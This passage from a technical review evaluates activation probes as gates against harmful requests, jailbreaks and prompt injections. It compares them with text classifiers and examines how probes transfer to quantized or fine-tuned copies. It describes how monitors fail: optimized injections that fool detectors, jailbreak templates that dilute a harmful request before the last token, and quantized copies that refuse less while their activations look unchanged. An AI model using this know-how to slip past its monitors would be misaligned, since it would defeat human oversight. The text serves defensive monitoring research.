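The 2-billion-parameter model is clearly the worst on held-out datasets, though an operator looking only at the middle column would pick it because it takes the least compute and scores as well as any. When InjecAgent, the set of injected tool results, was held out, the Llama classifier caught 99% of the attacks and the classifier on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Larger models were not always much better, however. A partial test on Llama-3.3-70B gave a held-out accuracy of 82.5%, against 81.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

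### Comparison with text classifiers

Fomin compared the Llama probe with three alternatives that work from text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is an attack classifier with 86 million parameters, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier with 8 billion. The third was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, acting as a judge that labels each prompt safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each method caught. The probe's result is to the right of each alternative's, with the probe's threshold set to match that alternative's false-positive rate on harmless datasets.

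| Attack type | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at 0.4% | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% | Llama as judge | Probe at 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 37 | 46 | 97 | 64 | 86 | 67 |
| Jailbreak | 49 | 20 | 29 | 56 | 60 | 63 |
| Injection in e-mail, code or table | 37 | 21 | 27 | 60 | 7 | 65 |
| Injection in tool result | – | 24 | – | 88 | 22 | 95 |
| Password extraction | 100 | 12 | 15 | 54 | 32 | 63 |

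The probe did much better than Llama Guard on everything except plain harmful requests, which Llama Guard was built to catch. Fomin concludes that probes lead all three alternatives on injections, but the table does not support this for Prompt Guard 2, which caught more injections in e-mails, code and tables at the same false-positive rate. (Neither Meta classifier accepts the tool definitions that an agent's prompt contains, so Fomin could not test them on tool results.)

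A judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. In a separate test on a smaller set of prompts, adding three worked examples raised the judge's detection of injections from 11% to 46%, with 3.5% false positives. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% but also flagged 19% of the harmless prompts, which is too many for practical use. The probe caught 68% with 3.4% false positives, so it still outperformed the judge given worked examples, though by a much smaller margin than in the table.

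That advantage may not come from the activations themselves, because Fomin trained the probe on the benchmark's other datasets but used the alternatives without training them on that data. A text classifier trained on the same data would be a better comparison. When Mishra and colleagues trained a sentence-embedding classifier and their probes on the same examples, the classifier matched the probes on reworded prompts.

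At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe's false-positive rate on harmless prompts was 6.8%. *Looking Inside*, Zenity Labs' plain-language account of the system, calls the rate "still quite high" and suggests using the probe as one part of a larger, cascaded system rather than as a complete gate.

### Training data without the shortcut

Building both classes from the same sources is one way to avoid the dataset shortcut. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for prompt injection. It used 10,000 harmless passages from Wikipedia and the instruction dataset Alpaca, and 10,000 contaminated passages made by inserting instructions into text from the same sources. A classifier therefore has to detect the inserted instruction or some trace of the insertion, because recognizing the source of a passage doesn't separate the two groups.

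The detector runs the text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applies a linear classifier to the last token's residual stream, at whichever layer works best on validation data. Its false-positive rate averaged 0.5% across six harmless benchmarks, and it missed an average of 1.4% of attacks across eight attack sets. Meta's original Prompt Guard missed 8.7% of the same attacks and flagged 40% of the harmless texts.

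PIShield's task is narrower than Fomin's, which probably explains part of the difference in results. PIShield looks for any instruction in text that should contain only data. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the gate must separate the page from the user's request and score the page alone. The gate can do this when the software knows which text came from outside, but this approach wouldn't work for a jailbreak typed by the user.

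Ordinary, harmless documents can also contain the kind of instructions PIShield is designed to detect, such as an e-mail that says "please send me the figures by Friday". Zou and colleagues acknowledge that such text may cause false positives. Their harmless benchmarks consist largely of passages and questions for testing reading and knowledge, so the 0.5% false-positive rate might not hold for a company's e-mail.

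Zou and colleagues found layers that worked well in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but none in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. An operator should therefore choose an instruction-tuned surrogate for this task. The researchers also suggest using a small open model as the detector when the production model is closed, like GPT-4. Their error rates measure how well the detector's output matches the labels, so they don't test this pairing.

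The PIShield paper also tests attackers who know the detector. An automated search adjusted the injected text to fool the classifier while still making the production model follow its instructions. PIShield missed at most 2% of these attacks, but the search ran for only 100 steps per attack, and a determined attacker could try for longer.

Detectors of harmful requests can also do well on unfamiliar datasets. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, trained their detector on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested it on that dataset's test set and seven other datasets. At several layers, the detector measures how far a prompt's vector lies from the average harmful vector and the average harmless one, adjusting for how widely the vectors spread in each direction. It then takes a weighted sum of the results across layers.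 With an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the reader, the average F1 was 88.3 out of 100. Llama Guard 3 scored 79.6, and WildGuard, a guard model from the group that built the training dataset, scored 88.9.

This is much more encouraging than Fomin's result, although the benchmarks contain mainly harmful requests and jailbreaks, with no separate set of injected e-mails or tool results. The average also obscures a weak result on ToxicChat, a set of messages that people sent to a real chatbot, where F1 was only 69. Fomin tried a similar distance-based method with a single layer, which had a held-out accuracy of 76%, about six points below that of logistic regression.

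### Missed evidence before the last token

The detectors in the previous two studies use only the last token's vector. That vector can reflect the whole prompt, but it may not retain the signs of a harmful request, especially if a jailbreak surrounds the request with a long story and ends with something harmless.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested this directly. Doda used last-token probes trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then gave them the same harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates around them:

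| Share of prompts flagged | Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | Probe on Mistral-7B | Probe on OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

XSTest consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. The probes already flag a quarter to a third of these, so lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would raise an already high false-positive rate. Using a larger probe didn't consistently improve detection. The original probe compresses each vector to 64 numbers before classifying it. Increasing this to 1,024 raised detection from 72% to 78% on Llama but lowered it from 64% to 56% on OLMo.

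Doda then applied the same probes at every token. Software could locate the original request inside the template for 279 of the missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the probe's score was above the threshold at the request but had dropped below it by the last token.

The simplest fix is to block a prompt if any token has a high score. This caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt. On Llama, XSTest prompts averaged 0.998 on their highest-scoring token and 0.229 on their last token. But Doda trained the probes only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may be unreliable. The result therefore does not show that classifiers trained on whole token sequences fail, such as Kramár and colleagues' classifiers for Gemini, which also rely on high-scoring tokens.

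Doda's own alternative looks at the whole sequence. It shortens each token's vector to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values. For a prompt of T tokens, the score is

s = (log p_harm − log p_benign) / T

where p_harm and p_benign are the probabilities (strictly, probability densities) that the two models assign to the sequence. If a prompt has four tokens and the two logarithms are −40 and −48, then s = 8 / 4 = 2, and the positive score means that the harmful model fits better. Dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores merely because they are long.

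This method caught 97–98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6–15% of the XSTest prompts, depending on the reading model. But the jailbreaks were in templates and the XSTest prompts were not, so the method may partly be detecting the templates. A better test would put harmless requests into the same templates. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector, and lists jailbreaks of controlled length as future work.

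For a surrogate gate, the practical consequence is that the hook may have to copy every token's vector at the chosen layer.

### Thresholds and real users' prompts

A gate also needs a threshold, and the harmless prompts used to set it can make a large difference. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of detector on the internals of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. One was a linear probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of a sample from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the model. On WildChat, another set of real users' prompts, it flagged 15% to 26%.

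The likely reason for most of this is that Dolly's prompts are unusually easy. They scored lower than real users' prompts, and some of the probe's harmless training examples also came from Dolly. The threshold was therefore too low for ordinary traffic. The sample of only 200 prompts also makes the threshold imprecise, but the researchers calculate that chance would seldom push the real rate above about 9%, so it cannot explain most of the result.

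Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought the false-positive rate back to between 3% and 5%, but the probe's average detection rate over 12 families of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. With a target of 1% false positives, the best result for any of the four detectors on any model came from the linear probe on Llama 3, which detected 41.6% of attacks and had an AUROC of 0.938.

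A gate can miss most attacks of one kind even when its detector has a high AUROC, if the attacks' scores bunch just below the threshold. MTK, another of the detectors, compares a prompt's activations with those of a bank of reference prompts. On Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.942 for SAA, a family of jailbreaks that include a machine-optimized string of characters. Yet at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, it caught only 11% of them. The other 89% scored just below the threshold for that rate but still above most harmless prompts, which is why the AUROC was high. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, MTK caught all of them.

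Adding examples of a missed attack to the reference prompts can improve detection of that attack but weaken detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and the average for the other families dropped from 47% to 10%. After any such update, engineers need to retest the gate on every type of attack, including those it used to detect.

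A simpler filter, which flags unpredictable text, covered some of the gap. It caught all the SAA prompts on three of the four models, even with a target of 1% false positives, because SAA's optimized strings look like gibberish. It was poor at catching jailbreaks written in fluent prose. The surrogate can calculate the unpredictability score during the same prefill, but only if it runs all its layers instead of stopping at a middle one.

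Operators should therefore set the threshold using a sample of their own harmless traffic. They should score that sample with the exact surrogate they will run, because quantizing the surrogate may also shift the scores.

### False alarms in a million prompts

To calculate how many of a gate's blocks are correct, let p be the share of prompts that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

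share of blocks that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If 0.1% of prompts are malicious (p), a gate that blocks 90% of those (d) and 1% of harmless prompts (f) will block 900 malicious and 9,990 harmless prompts out of a million. Only about 8% of its blocks are then correct. Catching all 1,000 malicious prompts would raise that share to just 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

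The next table shows the same calculation for some of the measured rates, again assuming that 0.1% of a million prompts are malicious and that all the attacks are of the type tested.

| Detector and attacks | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Malicious prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin's probe, injections in e-mail, code or tables | 60.4% | 3.0% | 604 | 29,970 | 2% |
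| Same probe, higher threshold | 20.5% | 0.4% | 205 | 3,996 | 5% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues' probe on Llama 3, jailbreaks | 41.6% | 0.4% | 416 | 3,996 | 9% |
| PIShield, injections | 98.6% | 0.5% | 986 | 4,995 | 16% |

(Tehabsim and colleagues aimed for 1% false positives, and the probe's actual rate on new prompts was 0.4%.)

None of these detectors would work well as the only filter on ordinary traffic, so a cascade like the one Zenity Labs suggests makes sense. In the 90% example, the surrogate would pass the 10,890 prompts it flagged, about 1% of the traffic, to a slower and more accurate classifier. If that classifier correctly labelled 95% of the malicious prompts and 95% of the harmless ones, the system would block 855 malicious prompts and about 500 harmless ones, so 63% of its blocks would be correct.

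The calculation assumes that the second classifier is as accurate on the prompts the first one misclassified as it is on other prompts. A second probe on the same activations would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so the second stage should use different information, such as the prompt's text.

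## The mathematical argument for matching layers

A surrogate's layers need to match the production model's closely only if engineers train the probe on the production model's activations and then run it on the surrogate's. In all the labelled-prompt tests above, they trained the probe on the surrogate's activations, so no layers needed to match.

### Moving a probe from the production model

An operator may want to reuse the production model's existing probe on the surrogate because its threshold has already been tested. The weights w and offset b stay the same, and the surrogate's vector h replaces the production model's. The score keeps its meaning only if the two vectors are close for the same prompt, at least in the direction of w.

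The probe has to read the same token in both models, so the models need the same tokenizer and chat template. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how strongly an activation vector depends on its own token by replacing one letter of a prompt with the character on a neighbouring key, keeping the number of tokens the same, and comparing activations before and after. At the changed token, the vector turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In Llama, the vectors at the end of two different prompts were only about 35 degrees apart. Changing the token the probe reads can therefore turn the vector further than changing the whole prompt.

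The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, so the text near the position the probe reads matters most. On Llama, about three small typing errors per message, mostly near the end, cut a last-token probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A probe on the average of the last 16 tokens lost less than one percentage point. These results compare a model with itself. A surrogate with a different template would have different final tokens on every prompt, which could easily do more harm.

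The gate can't simply pass on the production model's token numbers either, because each tokenizer numbers its tokens differently. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists the tokens that open typical refusals. A refusal beginning with "I" starts with token 40 in Qwen's chat models and token 306 in Llama 2's.

The widths must also match, or the product w·h is undefined. According to the configurations listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of width 4,096 and Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers of width 2,048. A probe trained on the larger model computes

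w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

but the smaller model's vector ends at h₂₀₄₈, so half of the weights have nothing to multiply. An engineer could fill the gap with zeros, and the software would then return a number, but it would be meaningless because the two models' coordinates don't correspond.

Depth matters because a layer's number gives only its position in a model's sequence of layers. Layer 16 is the midpoint of Llama 3.1 8B but the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Depth can differ even when the properties discussed so far match. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these two open-weight models share a tokenizer, a chat format and a width of 2,880, but the larger has 36 layers and the smaller has 24. A probe from layer 30 of the larger model would have the right width for the smaller model's vectors, but the smaller model has no layer 30.

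Relative depth is a reasonable first guess at which layers correspond, but it needs checking. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) supports it with models of 16 to 80 layers, though models of different widths can be similar only in how their activations are arranged, not number by number. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) paired layers by how strongly their activations correlated. They matched layer 20 of 26 in Gemma-2 2B with layer 33 of 42 in Gemma-2 9B, which is almost the same relative depth. The relative depths differed more when they matched layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small with layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium.

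### Why equal shapes are not enough

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, from different developers, both have 32 layers of width 4,096, according to the model list in *Command-V* (2025). A probe trained on one would run on the other without an error, but its score would probably be useless, because models with the same shape can represent information differently.

A two-dimensional example shows how a probe built for the production model can fail on a surrogate. Suppose the production model's activation is h = (3, 0) and the probe's weights are w = (1, 0), so w·h = 3. Suppose the surrogate does the same computation in a space rotated by 90 degrees, where each vector (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Its activation for the same prompt is (0, 3), so the unchanged probe gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0 instead of 3.

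The surrogate's own layers are unaffected, because training has fitted them to the turned space. If the production model's next layer reads the activation with weights (2, 1), it gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. The surrogate's next layer has the turned weights (−1, 2) and gets −1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6. In general, if Q is any rotation, then

(Qu)·(Qh) = u·h

because rotating two vectors together changes neither their lengths nor the angle between them.

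Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that this works for a whole transformer. The proof rotates the initial token vectors, every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the final output matrix. Between these steps, many models divide each vector by its length, an operation called RMSNorm. Rotation doesn't interfere with this because it leaves lengths unchanged. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which depends on the choice of coordinates, but the theorem applies once engineers move that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

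The rotated model gives the same output for every input, as *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) also proves. So a surrogate could answer every prompt as the production model does and still give a transferred probe the wrong activations. This is a problem for the definition of a proxy in *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis*, which requires only that the proxy imitate the model's behaviour.

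Separately trained models end up with activations in different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small research model, with identical layers and the same training dataset but separate training runs. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into features and rebuilds it from them, on one version and applied it to the others. From the third layer onward, the rebuilt activations were on average further from the originals than a constant guess. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of models at each layer, the autoencoder recovered 85% to 99% of the variation. Individual features still matched only loosely, so rotation did not account for the whole difference.

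The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A random rotation in d dimensions gives w·h a typical magnitude of |w||h|/√d. At a width of 4,096, a vector that pointed exactly along w and scored 3 before the rotation would typically score about ±3/64, or ±0.05, after it. With the offset of −1.5 from the earlier example, the final score would be close to σ(−1.5) = 0.18 for every prompt, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would forward them all.

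McCann's models are tiny, and the result has not been tested above 10 billion parameters. Still, it suggests that sharing a developer, an architecture and a dataset is not enough for a probe to transfer unchanged. One model's weights generally have to derive from the other's. Even then, long training can change the coordinates. For example, an autoencoder trained on an early checkpoint of one Pythia run also failed on the finished model.

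### Training the probe on the surrogate

If engineers train the probe on the surrogate's own activations, the surrogate can have any tokenizer, depth or width, because training finds weights that work in the surrogate's coordinates. In the two-number example, training could find (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and the score would still be 3. Fomin's four reading models had different shapes, and each got its own classifier.

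However, the mathematics doesn't connect the score of a probe trained on the surrogate to the production model. When a probe moves from the production model to a close copy, the copy's activation is h + e for some error e, and the score before the sigmoid changes by w·e. This change can't exceed |w||e|, so a small enough error guarantees nearly the same score. A probe trained on the surrogate has no original production-model score to compare with, so this bound doesn't apply. Its score and the production model's reply both depend on the prompt, but only an experiment can show how well one predicts the other.

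Kawasaki and Davis, for example, trained the classifiers for their 4-bit model on that model's own activations, so the classifiers could have reached the same high accuracy even if the model's layers had looked nothing like the original's.

Engineers can also learn a map A from the surrogate's activations to the production model's, possibly combining several layers, as in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026). If A is linear, then w·(Ah) = (Aᵀw)·h, so applying a probe w to the mapped activations is equivalent to applying another linear probe to the surrogate's own activations h. Engineers still have to test that probe against the production model's responses.

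### The four kinds of surrogate

The table applies these conditions to the surrogates from the background section. Any of the four can have a probe trained on its own activations.

| Surrogate | Same tokenizer and template | Same depth and width | Weights from the production model | Can a production probe move over unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, rounded | Usually, with some error |
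| Copy cut off at a middle layer | Yes | Yes, up to the cut | Yes | Yes, up to the cut |
| Smaller model in the same family | Often | No | Usually not | No |
| Unrelated open-weight model | Rarely | Only by coincidence | No | No |

Quantization preserves the number and shape of a model's layers because it changes only how software stores each weight. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix keeps those dimensions at 4 bits per weight. A smaller model in the same family saves memory by having fewer weights, so it needs fewer or narrower layers. Halving both the depth and the width removes roughly seven eighths of the weights in the layers, because it halves the number of layers and cuts most matrices to a quarter of their size.

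Some quantized copies use different coordinates from the original model. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream before rounding. Activations often have a few very large entries, which are hard to store in 4 bits. The rotation spreads them across coordinates, so (3, 0) might become (2.1, 2.1). The resulting 4-bit Llama 2 70B kept 99% of the original's performance on standard tasks, so an operator could easily miss that its coordinates had changed. An engineer who knows the rotation can fix the probe by applying the same rotation to w.

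Pruned copies need similar care. SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al.) rotates each block's activations and then deletes the coordinates that vary least to make the model narrower. An engineer can rotate w in the same way and delete the matching entries, but if most of w lay in the deleted directions, the probe would lose most of its signal.

A quantized copy may also save little memory. OpenAI stores the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b, which make up over 90% of the total, at 4.25 bits each. A 4-bit copy would be almost as large as the original, so an operator running this model would probably need another kind of surrogate.

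### Rounding and expert routing

If the original is a mixture-of-experts model, even a copy with exactly the same layers can send a token to different experts than the original does. In gpt-oss-120b, for example, a router picks 4 of 128 experts for each token at each layer.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses the two with the highest router scores. The scores are 2.10, 1.50, 1.46 and 0.30, so the router picks experts 1 and 2. In the quantized copy, rounding changes the scores to 2.08, 1.45, 1.48 and 0.31. No score changes by more than 0.05, but the router now picks experts 1 and 3. In both cases the second expert picked gets a weight of about 0.35. If expert 2's output is (1, 0) and expert 3's is (0, 1), the second expert's contribution to the residual stream changes from (0.35, 0) to (0, 0.35). For a probe with weights (1, 0), that contribution would fall from 0.35 to 0.

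Close calls like this are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with their compressed copies. The median gap in router score between the last expert chosen and the first one left out was only 0.05 to 0.08. Compressing the weights to 4 bits changed the set of chosen experts in 40% to 57% of cases, counting each token at each layer as one case.

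Keeping the router at full precision doesn't solve the problem, because the activations that reach it already contain errors from earlier layers. When Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on OLMoE in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, a measure of how much the expert choices changed fell by only a fifth.

However, the changes may do little damage. In Sakthivel and colleagues' experiment, 4-bit rounding replaced an average of 0.53 of OLMoE's eight chosen experts per token, almost always among the lowest-ranked. Making the full-precision model use the 4-bit copy's choices reproduced only 2.7% of the copy's decline in text prediction, so errors in the weights caused nearly all of it.

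*EAC-MoE* (2025) reports the opposite for Mixtral-8x7B and Deepseek-moe-16b-base, where imposing a quantized copy's routing on the original model significantly worsened its predictions. Mixtral uses only two experts per token, so replacing one changes half of the selection, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither study measured a probe's score. A classifier that reads individual experts' outputs is probably more affected by routing changes than one that reads the residual stream.

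### Matching layers and predicting behaviour

Moving a probe unchanged requires matching layers, but matching is not enough to predict what the production model will do, because a copy with exactly the right layers can still behave differently. When Felicio rounded a model's weights to 2 bits, the copy's most likely next token differed from the original's at 94% to 100% of positions, even though both had read the same preceding text.

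Even a perfect copy would not guarantee a good prediction, because a probe reduces the activation to one number. With w = (1, 0), the activations (3, 0) and (3, 5) both score 3. If refusal depends on a later layer with weights (0, 1), that layer computes 0 for the first prompt and 5 for the second, so the model may answer one and refuse the other. Production models also usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt with the same score each time can be refused once and answered the next.

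## Experiments on quantized and updated copies

A quantized copy has the same layers as the production model, so engineers can move a probe from one to the other unchanged, but rounding could make the probe's scores less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured this effect by training linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 16 bits, then applying the same probes to quantized and fine-tuned versions of both models.

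### Frozen probes on quantized copies

The probes' four tasks were to detect harmful prompts, detect personal information, detect high-stakes situations, and tell unsafe prompts from the harmless XSTest prompts that only sound dangerous. Each probe used the last token's residual stream at one of six layers, and Duan trained five probes per layer on overlapping samples of the data. Each combination of model version, task, layer and probe counts as one cell.

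The table shows the change in AUROC from each 16-bit model to its altered version. GPTQ and AWQ are quantization methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additional matrices, and QLoRA does the same on a 4-bit model.

| Change to the model | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells that lost 0.05 or more | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
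|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes library) | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ, Qwen only | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Weights and activations at 8 bits, Qwen only | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely affected how the probes ranked prompts. A fall of 0.006 in AUROC, for example from 0.950 to 0.944, means that a probe misorders six more of every 1,000 pairs of one bad and one harmless prompt. Only 16 of the 840 quantization cells lost 0.05 or more in AUROC.

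However, the 840 cells come from just seven quantized copies, two of Gemma and five of Qwen. Probes for the same task at neighbouring layers probably succeed or fail together, so the cells provide less evidence than 840 independent tests would. Both models are also small compared with most production models.

### Probes that go stale after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning did more damage than quantization. Duan got nearly identical results whether the LoRA matrices were kept separate or merged into the weights, so the damage came from the training and not from how the model was run. QLoRA did the most damage, even though 4-bit rounding alone did very little.

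Some probes degraded much more often than others. Across all the altered versions, 57% of the cells for personal information lost 0.05 or more, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for XSTest. Some of the fine-tuning runs taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations those probes relied on.

The altered models usually still encoded the information, but in a different direction. New probes that Duan trained on the altered models' activations in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. This suggested a repair that needs no labels. Engineers run the same prompts through the old and new versions, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the original probe to the mapped activations.

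Duan tried this on 216 cells, and it worked in all 111 that needed repair. The test for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but typical results were much better. For personal information, the repaired probes had an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, against 0.855 on the original models. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two versions.

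Duan also tried to predict which probes would go stale before running the altered model. The predictor used the task, the layer, the type of update and properties of the probe on the original model, such as how far apart the two classes were. For a type of update missing from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUROC, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.64, though this was a weak test because there were only two models. Such a predictor can help engineers decide which probes to check first, but it doesn't replace the checks.

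After fine-tuning the production model, the operator of a surrogate gate can either make a new quantized copy from it or keep the old one. The old probe may be less accurate on the new copy. It works as well as before on the old copy, but that copy no longer derives from the model answering users.

### Refusals can fall while the activations look the same

A copy on which probes work well may still behave differently from the original. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with their quantized copies. Seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits had refusal rates on harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points lower than their originals, while the quality of their ordinary answers held steady or improved. A second language model relabelled a large sample of the responses, and its labels confirmed all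 seven cases.

The number of bits alone did not determine the outcome. Kadadekar also tested six copies in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular for running models on personal computers. None showed this pattern, and their refusal rates changed by less than 3 points.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) describes the measurements inside these models in more detail. It uses cosine similarity to compare each copy's refusal direction with its original's. The refusal direction is a concept direction computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, about two thirds of the way through the model. The table combines these similarities with Kadadekar's refusal figures for the seven copies. BERTScore measures how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer.

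| Original and 4-bit copy | Cosine of refusal directions | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | 0.985 | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 0.980 | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 0.991 | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.982 | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 0.995 | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | 0.999 | −1.5 | −15.9 |
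| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | 0.998 | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The direction hardly changed in any of the copies. In Mistral, its length also stayed nearly the same, at 15.71 in the original and 15.75 and 15.81 in the copies, so harmful and harmless prompts were still about as far apart on average. An engineer looking only at these activations would have had no reason to suspect that the copies refused less.

A copy's response can change even when the probe's result does not, because the response also depends on the layers after the one the probe reads. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 6.4 along the refusal direction in the original and 6.3 in the copy, while harmless prompts score about 1.4 in both. A probe classifies the prompt correctly in both models. The later layers then compute a score for each possible first token of the reply. If the original's scores are 4.1 for "Sorry" and 4.0 for "Sure", rounding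 errors of 0.1 in each can reverse their order, and the copy starts to comply.

All four of Duan's tasks, including the XSTest one, labeled prompts by their content, so those probes could score perfectly on a copy that never refused anything. Qwen2.5-7B is the only model in both studies, and neither its AWQ copy nor its GPTQ copy is among Kadadekar's seven. Duan's AUROC figures therefore don't directly measure how well probes work on the copies that changed most, although the cosines suggest that probes for harmfulness would still work there.

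The choice of quantizer can determine whether quantization strengthens or weakens a fine-tuned behaviour. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a model that preferred pandas. The fine-tuned models then named the panda as their favourite animal with a probability of 53–56%, against 17% for controls. Quantizing them with HQQ, a 4-bit method, raised this to 61–67%, while NF4, another 4-bit method, lowered it to 28–30%. The two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%, and both preserved over 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning.

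Shuffling HQQ's errors among nearby weights, without changing the size of the errors, changed the preference to anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. An equally strong preference learned from text openly about pandas was much more stable. Safety training is also fairly explicit, so it may be more robust than the hidden preference, but Kadadekar's results show that it isn't always.

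If a gate has to predict the production model's compliance, engineers can't use the copy's responses as labels. For the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, such labels would be wrong on at least 68 of every 100 harmful test prompts. If the production model runs at 4 bits, the labels have to come from the 4-bit version's responses, not the 16-bit original's. This problem doesn't affect a gate that only has to recognize harmful prompts.

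### The noise floor of a cosine

Studies of quantized models often report a cosine close to 1 as evidence that a direction survived quantization. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B and its quantized copies, for both an 8-bit method and AWQ. For copies compressed by deleting weights, the cosine was 0.34 to 0.54. The paper concludes that quantized models keep the original model's refusal mechanism and therefore its safety, but the table of attack success rates covers only the copies with deleted weights.

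Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, argues that nobody can interpret such a number without knowing how much the direction varies by chance. Engineers estimate a direction from a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give a slightly different direction even in the same model. The typical cosine between two such estimates is what Varshney calls the noise floor. (It is a benchmark and not a minimum, because a direction that really changed can fall below it.)

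To derive it, suppose the true means of the harmful and harmless activations are a distance δ apart, and each of the d coordinates has a standard deviation of σ within a class. Split n prompts per class into two halves and compute a direction from each half. Each class mean now comes from n/2 prompts, so its error has variance 2σ²/n in every coordinate. Subtracting one mean from the other doubles this to 4σ²/n, and summing over the coordinates adds 4dσ²/n to the direction's expected squared length. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average in the dot product, which leaves δ². Therefore

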